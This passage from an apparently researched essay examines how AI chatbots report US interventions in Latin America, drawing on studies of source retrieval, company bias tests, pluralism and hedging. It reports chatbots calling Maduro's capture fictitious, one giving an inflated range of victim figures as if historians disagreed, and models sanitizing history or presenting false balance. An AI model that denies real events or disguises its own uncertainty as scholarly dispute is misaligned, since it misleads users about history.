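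Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center disputed that explanation in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the software that decides when to search. Searching is slow and expensive, and chatbots skip it when a question doesn't seem to need it. Perplexity's spokesman told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it used less computing power on it.

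A small test by an Indian journalist supports the Tow Center's view. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (Republic World, 5 January 2026) reports that ChatGPT used news articles for some answers. But when the journalist asked whether the raid was legal, ChatGPT called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president. The article attributes this to training data that ended in August 2025, which can't be right because Trump had been president for seven months by then. It is more likely that an older version of the model answered without searching.

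These denials hid an American attack, but they also contradicted Washington's account, since Trump had announced the raid himself. They may have continued for months. In April 2026 a blogger published a long conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly denied that Maduro had been captured (In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*). That is one user's chat, and nobody seems to have measured how often such denials happened.

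### What the chatbots said when they did search

The same Indian test comes closest to comparing how chatbots described the raid. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and gave both the US government's justification and the Venezuelan government's position. Asked whether the raid was the start of a US takeover, ChatGPT answered "Not yet in the strict sense", while Grok wrote that critics saw a "de facto takeover" that violated international law. All four chatbots said the United States was interested in Venezuela's oil. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity cited the UN Charter and norms of sovereignty on the legality of the raid.

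These answers go well beyond the drug-trafficking charges at the centre of Washington's stated case, but much of their content came from the journalist's questions. The questions used the word "captured" and already raised the suspicion about oil, so the test can't show what the chatbots would have called the raid or whether they would have mentioned oil unprompted. In Republic World's summary, the answers also contrast the two governments' positions and say little about Venezuelans who opposed both Maduro and the raid. The article mentions "multiple sources" without naming any, so it is still unclear whose reporting the chatbots relied on.

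### One story, several labels

The choice of outlet can determine what a model calls an event. On 1 October 2026, TIME published Cortellessa's interview with Trump, *What Trump Has Built* (2026), which reported that Trump had asked Grok in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Other outlets picked up the story within a day. Euronews' headline, *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026), calls the raid a kidnapping. The American left-wing site Truthout called it an "illegal invasion" (Zhang, *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela*, 2026). The Venezuelan newspaper La Verdad called it a "captura" (capture) in *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok sobre cómo reaccionarían* (2026). Russia's government newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, ran Makarychev's article (2026) under the heading "US armed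 aggression against Venezuela".

The labels don't correspond neatly to the outlets' countries. An American site used one of the harshest labels, and the Venezuelan newspaper La Verdad used the same word as most of the US press. La Verdad's article came from EFE, Spain's national news agency, which was relaying an American magazine's report. A chatbot that cited La Verdad would appear to be using a local source, but very little of the reporting would be Venezuelan.

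The outlets also differed on what Grok did. In the TIME passage that Goddard (2026) reprints in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, an official who was present recalled Grok describing Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. TIME doesn't claim in that passage that this persuaded Trump. Truthout says in its headline that Grok helped talk Trump into the invasion, and Makarychev writes that Grok encouraged him to seize Maduro and may have advised the earlier strikes on Venezuelan boats. A model that retrieved only one of these last two articles could repeat its larger claim as fact.

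The reported answer is weak evidence about Grok, because it rests on one person's memory of a conversation that lasted hours and it's unclear whether Grok searched the web. Much of the answer's description of Maduro is also well supported, so the fact that it suited a president who was considering a raid doesn't show that it was biased.

### How much local news do models retrieve?

The best evidence on sources covers ordinary news from Latin America. For *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) collected 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. They turned each headline into a question and sent it to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models with web search, making 49,207 requests. They then calculated what share of the news outlets in the results came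 from the country where the event took place.

They imitated four kinds of user to separate the effect of language from that of location. A "local" asks about a country from inside it, in its main language, as someone in Bogotá might ask about Colombia in Spanish. A "tourist" asks from the same place in English. A "diaspora" user asks from the United States in the local language, and a "foreigner" asks from the United States in English. The table shows how many percentage points each model's share of domestic news was above or below the search engines' average.

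| User | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −9.2 | −3.6 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | −4.1 | +1.5* | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | +1.0* | +5.9 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | −0.4* | +3.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

*Too small to distinguish from zero.

Local users were the only group that got less domestic news from every model than from search engines. Domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned to them, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. That drop is smaller than the foreign share of ordinary search results, which was already well over half. Other users got more domestic news from some models and less from others. GPT-4o mini gave English-speaking tourists more than search engines did, while Grok gave them less.

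Some models also drew on the same outlets repeatedly. Kerche and colleagues measured this with an "effective number" of outlets, which is one divided by the chance that two outlets, picked at random from two random answers, are the same. For foreigners asking about all nine countries, it was 13.7 for GPT-4o mini, 118 for Perplexity and 124 for Google. GPT-4o mini's sources therefore overlapped as much as if it had drawn evenly on about 14 outlets for the whole region. Part of the gap between GPT-4o mini and the other models may come from the method, because the researchers could see only the sources GPT-4o mini cited but counted everything the others retrieved. For local users, Grok drew on a wider range of outlets than Google did.

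The published results combine Spanish, Portuguese and French questions as "local language". Brazil was the only country where the questions were in Portuguese, and one of two where domestic outlets' average share was over half on every system. The other was Argentina, so the language is probably not the reason. Domestic shares broadly followed the number of websites registered under each country's domain, which favours countries with large online presses.

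Kerche and colleagues chart the models' percentages for Venezuela and Haiti but don't discuss them. For each country, the percentage was half or less on at least one system. The "local" questions for Haiti were in French, although nearly all Haitians speak Haitian Creole and far fewer are comfortable in French, so those results apply to a fairly small group of users.

### Foreign doesn't mean American

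A domestic share is weak evidence of whether a model gives Washington's account. For an event in Caracas, a newspaper in Bogotá or Madrid counts as foreign, just as the *New York Times* does, and the main results don't show how many of the foreign outlets were American.

One example in the paper is more relevant to this question. Asked who had campaigned for the release of a US Air Force veteran held in Venezuela, Grok reported the family's gratitude to Trump. Its first six sources were Fox News, NBC, the *New York Times*, the Associated Press, the *Washington Post* and India's *Economic Times*, with no Venezuelan outlet among them. However, the question asked for the account of an American family, which American reporters were best placed to give.

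Several other sample questions have the same problem. Two counted as Venezuelan are about American legal cases over migrants, and one counted as Mexican is about a festival weekend in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois. A researcher reviewed the headlines to remove events that didn't belong to the country, but missed some. These questions lower the domestic share on every system, so the 41.3% figure is less reliable than the comparison between models and search engines.

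More Venezuelan sources would not necessarily have improved the answers either. ioplus' *The Venezuela crisis proves our reality has been hacked by AI* describes Venezuela as a country where press freedom had "virtually disappeared". A model that relied on domestic outlets might have given readers more of the Maduro government's narrative. Many independent Venezuelan journalists work in exile, and a method that assigns websites to countries partly by registration or traffic could count their outlets as foreign.

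The study also predates the US strikes on Venezuelan boats, which began in September 2025. All four models are now old, and most were small for their time, so it is still unclear whether current models retrieve more local news about a US military operation.

### From sources to answers

Kerche and colleagues counted outlets without judging what the models wrote. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) assessed the answers instead. In 2025 the team asked the free versions of eight chatbots short, neutral questions about 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, in English and local languages. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Five of the countries were Latin American: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru.

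Scores varied within the region. Brazil scored 4.38 for accuracy, tied with Egypt for the best result, and 4.12 for balance, the highest reported. Peru had the lowest balance score, at 3.38. Answers about Peru's internal war generally included the truth commission's findings, with less coverage of continuing disputes over how to teach and commemorate the war. On Argentina's dictatorship, most chatbots got the outline right but varied in how carefully they handled the disputed number of victims.

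Topics involving historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98 overall, compared with 4.13 for social policy. Another panel of experts might not have found such a small difference. Dragomir and colleagues suggest that chatbots do better on topics with plenty of well-documented, English-language material. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't record which sources the answers used.

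None of the 30 topics was a US intervention. Henry Kissinger privately encouraged Argentina's junta in 1976, but the published scores don't show whether the experts marked down answers on Argentina that left this out. An answer with a balance score of 4 could have treated all the Argentine parties fairly and ignored the US role.

### Who else can influence the sources

On the night of the raid, some people on X asked Grok about footage from Caracas hours before Trump announced the capture, according to an Atlantic article quoted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*. An earlier CJR article explains that Grok can draw directly on posts on X, and Elon Musk owns both. The Atlantic's writer worried that owners like Musk could manipulate how chatbots report events. The excerpt gives no evidence that anyone did so that night, and unverified posts were a more immediate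 problem.

Governments can also try to fill the gap. DFRLab's *How Russia’s influence machine mobilized immediately after Maduro’s capture* (2026) traces material about the raid through the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian state media and similar content. The network's site for American readers relied heavily on English-language Telegram channels, including one popular among Trump supporters. Lawfare had warned in 2025 that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate news sites, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. DFRLab shows that chatbots could have found this material, but not that they used it.

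Spanish speakers may be more likely than English speakers to get false answers. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots repeated more false claims in Spanish than in English, though Russian and Chinese had the highest failure rates. The audit covered news in general and was done before the raid.

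Outside researchers may soon be able to see more of how ChatGPT chooses its sources. In August 2026 the European Union designated it a very large online search engine. Kerche and colleagues point out that this obliges OpenAI to assess the risks of its source selection and lets approved researchers request data. But the law covers risks within the EU, so researchers may be able to study what ChatGPT retrieves about Venezuela for a user in Madrid but not for one in Caracas.

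## Do methods for balancing answers change the account?

Telling a model to be unbiased changes its answers very little, but telling it to take a country's side can reverse them. Developers have trained their chatbots to treat opposing sides of American politics more equally, but nobody has shown that this broadens the chatbots' accounts of foreign interventions. None of the published tests of these methods includes an open question about a Latin American coup, so the results here have to be extrapolated from other kinds of questions.

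### Asking for an unbiased answer

The simplest method is to add a request for fairness to the question. Salnikov and colleagues added the sentence "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes" to their forced-choice test. In a separate run, they told the models "You are a Chinese patriot" and instructed them to answer from the Chinese perspective. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models chose the Chinese version of disputes between the United States and China.

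| Model | No instruction | Told to be unbiased | Told to be a Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.4 | 16.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.8 | 21.4 | 92.9 |
| GigaChat-Max | 14.3 | 14.3 | 100.0 |

When told to be unbiased, three of the four models chose the Chinese version slightly less often. GPT-4o-mini chose the American version 83.3% of the time, up from 81.0%, but with 42 answers per model, that is a difference of one answer. No model's total for the American version changed by more than two answers. On the 25 events that set the United States against the Soviet Union, no model's total changed by more than one.

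The instruction did more in a few other comparisons. With it, Qwen chose the British version over the Soviet one for four of 11 events, down from six, and more often called both versions equally correct. The paper's appendix cites shifts like this as a sign that prompting "helps reduce bias", but its main text more fairly describes the effect as limited and inconsistent. Calling two versions equally correct is an improvement only if the evidence for them is about equal.

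It isn't surprising that the sentence did so little, because a model can't act on it without some idea of which answer is biased. If training has made the American statement look like the accurate one, the model will treat the answer it was already going to give as unbiased. The word "stereotypes" also suggests prejudice about groups of people, which has little to do with who started a trade war. In an open-ended answer about a coup, the sentence might remove some loaded words, but it gives the model no reason to add a fact it would otherwise leave out.

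### Assigning a viewpoint

The patriot instruction worked on all four models, including the American ones. The models could evidently recognise the Chinese version when instructed to, so their usual choices don't come from an inability to tell the two sides apart. Even when Salnikov and colleagues combined the patriot instruction with the request for fairness, the models chose the Chinese version in 86 to 100% of their answers.

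This is good evidence that models follow instructions about perspective, but weaker evidence that they understand it. Both statements were already in the prompt, so a model only had to pick the one a Chinese patriot would prefer. Writing a Chinese account of the dispute from scratch would be much harder.

In disputes that didn't involve China, the models seem to have played a Chinese patriot fairly crudely, as someone who is against the West. On US-Soviet events, the patriot instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American version from 76% to 40% and raised its choice of the Soviet version from 16% to 48%. Qwen and Llama also shifted towards the Soviet version, while GigaChat didn't change. A real Chinese patriot might have chosen differently, because China and the Soviet Union were rivals from about 1960 and fought on their border in 1969.

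Research on personas suggests the same conclusion. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared people's answers with those of models told to speak as members of the same demographic groups. The models often sounded more like outsiders describing a group than like its members, and their answers varied less than the members' answers did.

For Guatemala, the first difficulty would be deciding whose perspective to request. Árbenz's supporters and Castillo Armas's exiles both called themselves patriots, and a landowner, an army officer and a K'iche' farmer who got land under Decree 900 would have given different accounts. An instruction to answer "from the Guatemalan perspective" doesn't specify which account to give, so the model selects one without the user seeing that it has.

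Assigning a viewpoint also helps only people who already suspect that something is missing. A direct question is simpler, and in Rojas Sepúlveda's small test it was enough to bring out the American role in Chile. "Were any foreign governments involved?" is a neutral question that people can ask without knowing anything about the case.

### What the developers' rules ask for

Developers, unlike users, can change a model's answer before anyone asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it said that models should give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists that version's rules, which include "Assume an objective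 point of view" and a rule that models should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules, so they are defaults that users can change.

The 2025 text goes further than these headings. It says a model should give each view attention in proportion to its support and the strength of the evidence, and should keep the same stance on controversial issues for users around the world. A model that followed both rules would not attribute Guatemala's coup to one cause in English and another in Spanish. But the rules don't specify whose support counts, and a view's support can differ greatly between Washington and Guatemala City.

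Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the constitution requires Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should also use neutral terms instead of loaded ones and avoid false balance. Anthropic applies these principles first in post-training, where it rewards answers that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. It then includes explicit directions on political neutrality in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation in its Claude.ai app.

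These rules for describing a coup are sensible, and a historian could accept nearly all of them. But readers can learn from them only what a company wants, and need the published tests to see which parts the companies check.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its model GPT-5 then graded ChatGPT's answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, the grader looked for five faults:

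- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting others
- refusing a political question without good reason

Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst bias scores, at 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced the most.

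OpenAI also ran its grader on real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's users are similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about one in 600 political answers is biased. The estimate counts only the kinds of bias that the grader checks for.

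Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The prompts in each pair are requests for the same help with opposing positions. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are of comparable depth and quality, so a long essay for one side and a single sentence for the other would score badly. It also records whether each answer acknowledges other viewpoints and whether the model being tested refused.

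| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

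The 2025 scores come from Fortune (2025), and the latest come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). Small differences between the rows mean little because Anthropic updates the test from time to time.

Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the newer model did better because it was fairer with two kinds of request, those for humorous stories that argue a political position and those for attempts to persuade the user of one. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. A question about what happened in Guatemala in 1954 is neither kind of request, so the higher score is almost no evidence about the answer a user would get.

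Outside checks give some support to the scores from company tests, which are open to doubt because the company's own model grades them. The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by software, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 36 mirror-image pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic found both models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. The site's repeated tests gave stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

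The choice of grader can still affect the result. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

### Balance between two American parties

Both tests measure balance within American politics. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles, and wrote the questions in US English. Anthropic said at publication that its test covered current US political debate and did not assess international contexts. Some topics may still involve foreign policy, but a pair of prompts on defence spending, for example, would contrast two American positions.

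OpenAI's sample questions on immigration show how much this leaves out. The charged liberal version asks why "we" are funding a racist militarisation of the border, and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". The neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. All of them treat migration as something that happens to the United States. None asks why people leave Honduras or Guatemala, or whether US policy there had anything to do with it, so a model could answer every version impeccably without mentioning either.

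A paired test has the same limitation because it only compares the two answers with each other. Suppose a tester asks a model for two essays on the 1954 coup, one arguing that the operation protected American security and the other arguing that it damaged America's reputation. The model could get full marks for two excellent essays of equal length that each acknowledge the other side, even if both centred on Washington and neither mentioned Decree 900 or what happened to Guatemalans afterwards.

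How much balancing the two US parties' views changes the account depends on the intervention. On the contras, it would bring in many of the arguments against Reagan's policy. On Guatemala in 1954, it would have changed little because the parties agreed. The capture of Maduro in 2026 falls in between. Many Democrats objected that Trump hadn't asked Congress first, which is a serious point about American law but not the main one for Venezuelans.

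The fourth fault on OpenAI's list is neglecting other perspectives, which is different from omitting facts. The CIA's funding of Allende's opponents is a settled fact, so a grader looking for missing viewpoints could easily pass a plain answer on Chile that never mentions the United States.

OpenAI expects its method to work outside the United States because early results suggested that the main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. That is probably true of the kinds of bias, since a chatbot can neglect one side of a Peruvian dispute just as it can neglect one side of an American one. But someone still has to decide what the sides are, and US party platforms won't help with that. OpenAI's test also did not cover web search.

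In April 2026, Anthropic said it had checked whether questions about elections around the world triggered a web search, and that it planned to point Brazilian users to reliable voting information. These measures help people vote, but they don't test how Claude describes Brazil's past.

The tests would still be useful for history with different prompts. Historians could write prompt pairs that set a Guatemalan land reformer against a Guatemalan landowner, or a Chilean Christian Democrat against a Chilean Socialist, and use the same grader to compare the answers. Anthropic has published its prompts and method, so anyone could try this.

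### The US government's neutrality rules

The companies also have a commercial reason to focus on American partisanship. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

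Agencies must write these conditions into contracts, and a company that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to get documents from suppliers about how their models work and to give staff a way to report answers that break the rules.

The order doesn't cover public chatbots, but companies usually build them from the same models as the products it does cover. Fortune listed OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that have to deal with the rules. The Decoder, a technology news site, thought the companies' bias tests were likely a response to the rules, but noted that Anthropic's post didn't say so.

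The demand for historical accuracy helps with questions about coups, because a model that repeated Dulles's claim that Guatemalans had acted alone would fail it. The neutrality condition adds little, because the order's examples of ideology are all domestic, chiefly diversity programmes and ideas about race and gender, and it doesn't mention other countries' views. A model that described every intervention through the debate between Democrats and Republicans would still meet that condition.

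The US government may be a poor judge of whether accounts of its own covert operations are neutral, since it is a party to the dispute. The State Department's censored 1983 volume on Guatemala makes this a reasonable worry. But there is no public case so far of an agency rejecting a model over how it described a foreign intervention, and the order's wording gives an agency little basis for rejecting an accurate answer.

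### Setting out several viewpoints

A model could also set out the main competing accounts instead of looking for one balanced account. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used the term Overton pluralism for answering with the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. The paper distinguishes this from adopting a particular viewpoint on request, as the four models did when told to be Chinese patriots.

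For Guatemala, such an answer would first state what nobody disputes, including that the CIA planned and paid for the operation. It would then say that some historians stress fear of communism, others United Fruit's interests, and others the region's dictators, and give a sentence on the evidence for each. This is close to what a good textbook does. It would suit questions about motive, but not the question of whether the CIA was involved, which has only one reasonable answer.

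The best measurement so far suggests that models fall well short of representing every viewpoint. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 people, chosen to resemble the US population, about 60 questions. They grouped the participants by viewpoint and had them rate how well eight models' answers represented their own view. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, as judged by the people who held them, so 1.0 would mean that every group felt represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored highest.

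A typical answer left most groups feeling unrepresented. The models come from companies that advertise their neutrality, and the result suggests that avoiding a slant is easier than representing every group. Length may also be a factor, because a two-paragraph answer has room for only a few views.

The method can't be applied to coups without changing who takes part. Its participants were all in the United States, so a view common among Guatemalans but rare among Americans would not have formed a group, and a model would not have been penalized for leaving it out. A version for the Guatemalan coup would need Guatemalan participants and a rule for views that are popular but false. Many Chileans believed in Plan Z, a left-wing murder plot that the junta invented. An answer that presented this belief as one reasonable view so that they felt represented would give a distorted account.

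### Answering from sources in several languages

If what a model learned in training is one-sided, a developer can give it documents in several languages and have it answer from those. Bryan Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* by asking models which country a disputed territory belongs to and giving them Wikipedia passages. The dataset covers 49 languages. Models that received passages in several languages answered more consistently and with less geopolitical bias than models that received passages only in the language of the question.

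This is the most encouraging result among the methods that change what a model reads. But it concerns short answers about who owns a piece of land, and a historical account needs more than consistency. A model could give the same incomplete story of a coup in every language. Li and colleagues also found that the languages of the passages models cited varied much more when the question was in a language with little text online. Speakers of K'iche' might therefore get the least predictable mix of sources.

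Adding languages helps when their writers had a stake in the event or access to its archives. The pattern Xia and Gomez-Zara found suggests that including the Portuguese Wikipedia article on Guatemala might add little beyond length. For the coup in Chile, however, a Portuguese source could describe Brazil's part, which most English and Spanish summaries omit. Using several languages also requires the system to run more searches and read more pages.

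Citing sources in several languages doesn't guarantee that the sources are independent. A model that cited both TIME and La Verdad on Trump's questions to Grok would look balanced while relying on a single interview.

### Latam-GPT

Chile's response to one-sided data is to train a model on better data. Latam-GPT's builders took Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and continued its pretraining on text from Latin America and Spain. This is much cheaper than building a new model, but Latam-GPT probably learned most of its Cold War history from Meta's training data, before any Latin American institution was involved.

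Waight and colleagues showed that continued pretraining on Chinese state media can change a model's political answers. But the older Llama model they used had very little Chinese in its original training data. Llama 3.1 was already trained on a great deal of Spanish and Portuguese, so new documents in those languages should influence it less.

The same experiment also shows a risk, because a model trained on official text will pick up official views. Governments, libraries and universities are natural sources of training text for a regional model, and some of that text will contain their countries' national narratives. A Guatemalan school textbook written under military rule in the 1970s, for example, is local but could still repeat Castillo Armas's version of 1954.

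No published test shows how Latam-GPT describes a coup. It may well correct prejudices about food, place names or everyday customs, where the main problem is missing information. Accounts of interventions are harder to correct. The plain answers about the Chilean coup in Rojas Sepúlveda's thesis were already local in that they were in Spanish and named only Chileans. If short Spanish summaries of the coup usually omit the United States, training on more of them could make the omission more common.

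Latam-GPT and the Llama model it came from are both available to download, so it would be easy to test what the added text changed. Asking both models what happened in Chile in 1973, many times and in the same words, would show this fairly directly.

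## How can even-handedness be told from hedging?

A method that makes a chatbot's answers sound more balanced may only make them vaguer, and readers who don't already know the history often can't tell the difference from the wording. "Some critics argue that the United States overthrew Árbenz to protect United Fruit" is accurate, because historians still disagree about Washington's motive. The same phrasing is evasive in "Some critics argue that the CIA armed the exiles who invaded Guatemala," because the agency's own files confirm that it did.

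Hedging, or qualifying a statement, is a fault only when the evidence doesn't call for it. ChatGPT's hedge was reasonable when it told Perry that the effect of American money in Nicaragua was debated, but it would have been evasive to say that people debated whether anyone had paid the money.

### The case for caution

Governments release their files late and with gaps, so an unqualified statement can turn out to be wrong when more files appear. The State Department's 1983 volume on Guatemala left out the covert operation entirely, and files that are still closed may contain similarly important facts.

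Chatbots' own errors are an even better reason for caution. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In any one language, at most about half of a chatbot's answers fully agreed with a baseline the researchers drew from expert accounts. Answers about lesser-known massacres were usually worse than answers about famous ones. The answers date from September 2023, and current models probably do better, but many coups are also lesser known. OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, along with giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

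A person who asks about Allende may be a student, a retired officer or the daughter of a political prisoner, and a chatbot has little standing to tell any of them what to feel. Makhortykh and colleagues warn that moralising makes chatbots seem to have a moral authority they lack, and found that the chatbots' moral comments were uneven across groups of victims. If a company's chatbot repeated one verdict on Henry Kissinger in millions of conversations, that verdict could reach more people than any historian's.

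### The case against false balance

Journalists who fall into false balance often mean well, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026). They want to present both sides and let the audience decide, which works for opinions but not for facts that anyone can check. One of the paper's examples is a passage that accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning this. The paper also cites research showing that a false claim can sway an audience even when a correction comes with it. If so, a chatbot that mentions the Chilean junta's claim about Plan Z for balance could leave some readers believing it, even if the chatbot adds that the plot was invented.

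Covert operations make the problem worse, because governments design them to be deniable. If a denial were enough to make a fact "disputed", the government that hid its role best would get the most cautious description. A chatbot that hedges about the CIA's role in Guatemala is casting doubt on something the agency itself no longer denies.

A hedge can also misrepresent whose doubt it is. Historians put the number of Jews killed at Babyn Yar in September 1941 at around 33,000, but in the Ukrainian study ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. A reader would assume that historians disagreed by that much, when the uncertainty was ChatGPT's own. It would have been more honest for ChatGPT to say it wasn't sure of the exact figure. The phrase "some critics argue" has the same problem when a model uses it to cover a gap in its knowledge.

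The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly apply to different sentences. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post, suggests that models separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of being "vaguely both sidesist". The claim that the CIA secretly funded Allende's opponents is empirical. Whether the funding was right depends partly on the reader's values, and a chatbot can leave that question open while stating plainly that the funding happened. Similarly, the gaps in the files give a chatbot reason to be cautious about what the missing pages might contain, but it can still state what the released pages confirm.

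Pressure from users doesn't necessarily push models into false balance either. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who were sceptical of science, and none moved towards treating the two sides as equal. Llama asserted the scientific consensus about three times as strongly as before, while Qwen mainly softened its tone, which the paper calls "surface hedging". This is only partly reassuring for history, because a model that responded as Llama did when asked about Washington's motives in 1954 would be presenting one school of historians' view as the truth. *Same question, different history* uses the term "erasure" for a similar fault, in which a model credits a disputed invention to one claimant as settled fact and leaves out the others.

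A sensible rule therefore has to cover both faults. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tries this by instructing models that answer from retrieved documents to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, whatever the length or tone of the documents. The models must also report disagreement if the question is "genuinely contested". That last condition is difficult because the model still has to identify which questions are contested.

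### How often models sanitize or balance falsely

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurement in *Preserving Historical Truth*. They built HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries, and wrote two short accounts of each. One follows mainstream scholarship, and the other is a distorted version, which they call "revisionist", promoted by a government or political movement. On China's 1979 war with Vietnam, for example, the factual account describes a punitive invasion with heavy casualties and no clear victory, while the distorted one describes a successful "self-defensive counterattack".

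The researchers had a language model turn each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a pair of arguments for and against a claim. Five models answered all 5,500 requests. Three judging models decided by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The table shows how often the answers failed this test when the request was neutral.

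| Model | Answers not closer to the factual account |
|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% |

The judges also sorted the failed answers by type. Few stated the distorted account as the truth (0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 4.2% of Mistral's). Sanitization and false balance together made up 71.5% to 86.3% of failures, depending on the model. The rest were mostly factual answers with soft wording or small errors, so the rates in the table somewhat overstate the problem.

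The mix of failures varied between models. Sanitization accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or about 6% of its answers. False balance accounted for 44.7% of Grok's failures, or about 5% of its answers. Ortu and colleagues call sanitization the main failing of every model, but in their own figures Grok's false balance was more common than its sanitization.

The test may have produced some of that false balance by penalizing Grok for doing what the user asked. In the debate scenario, the user asks for arguments on both sides, but an answer that gives them without saying which account is correct counts as false balance. Debates made up one request in 11, so neutral answers to about half of them could explain Grok's whole score.

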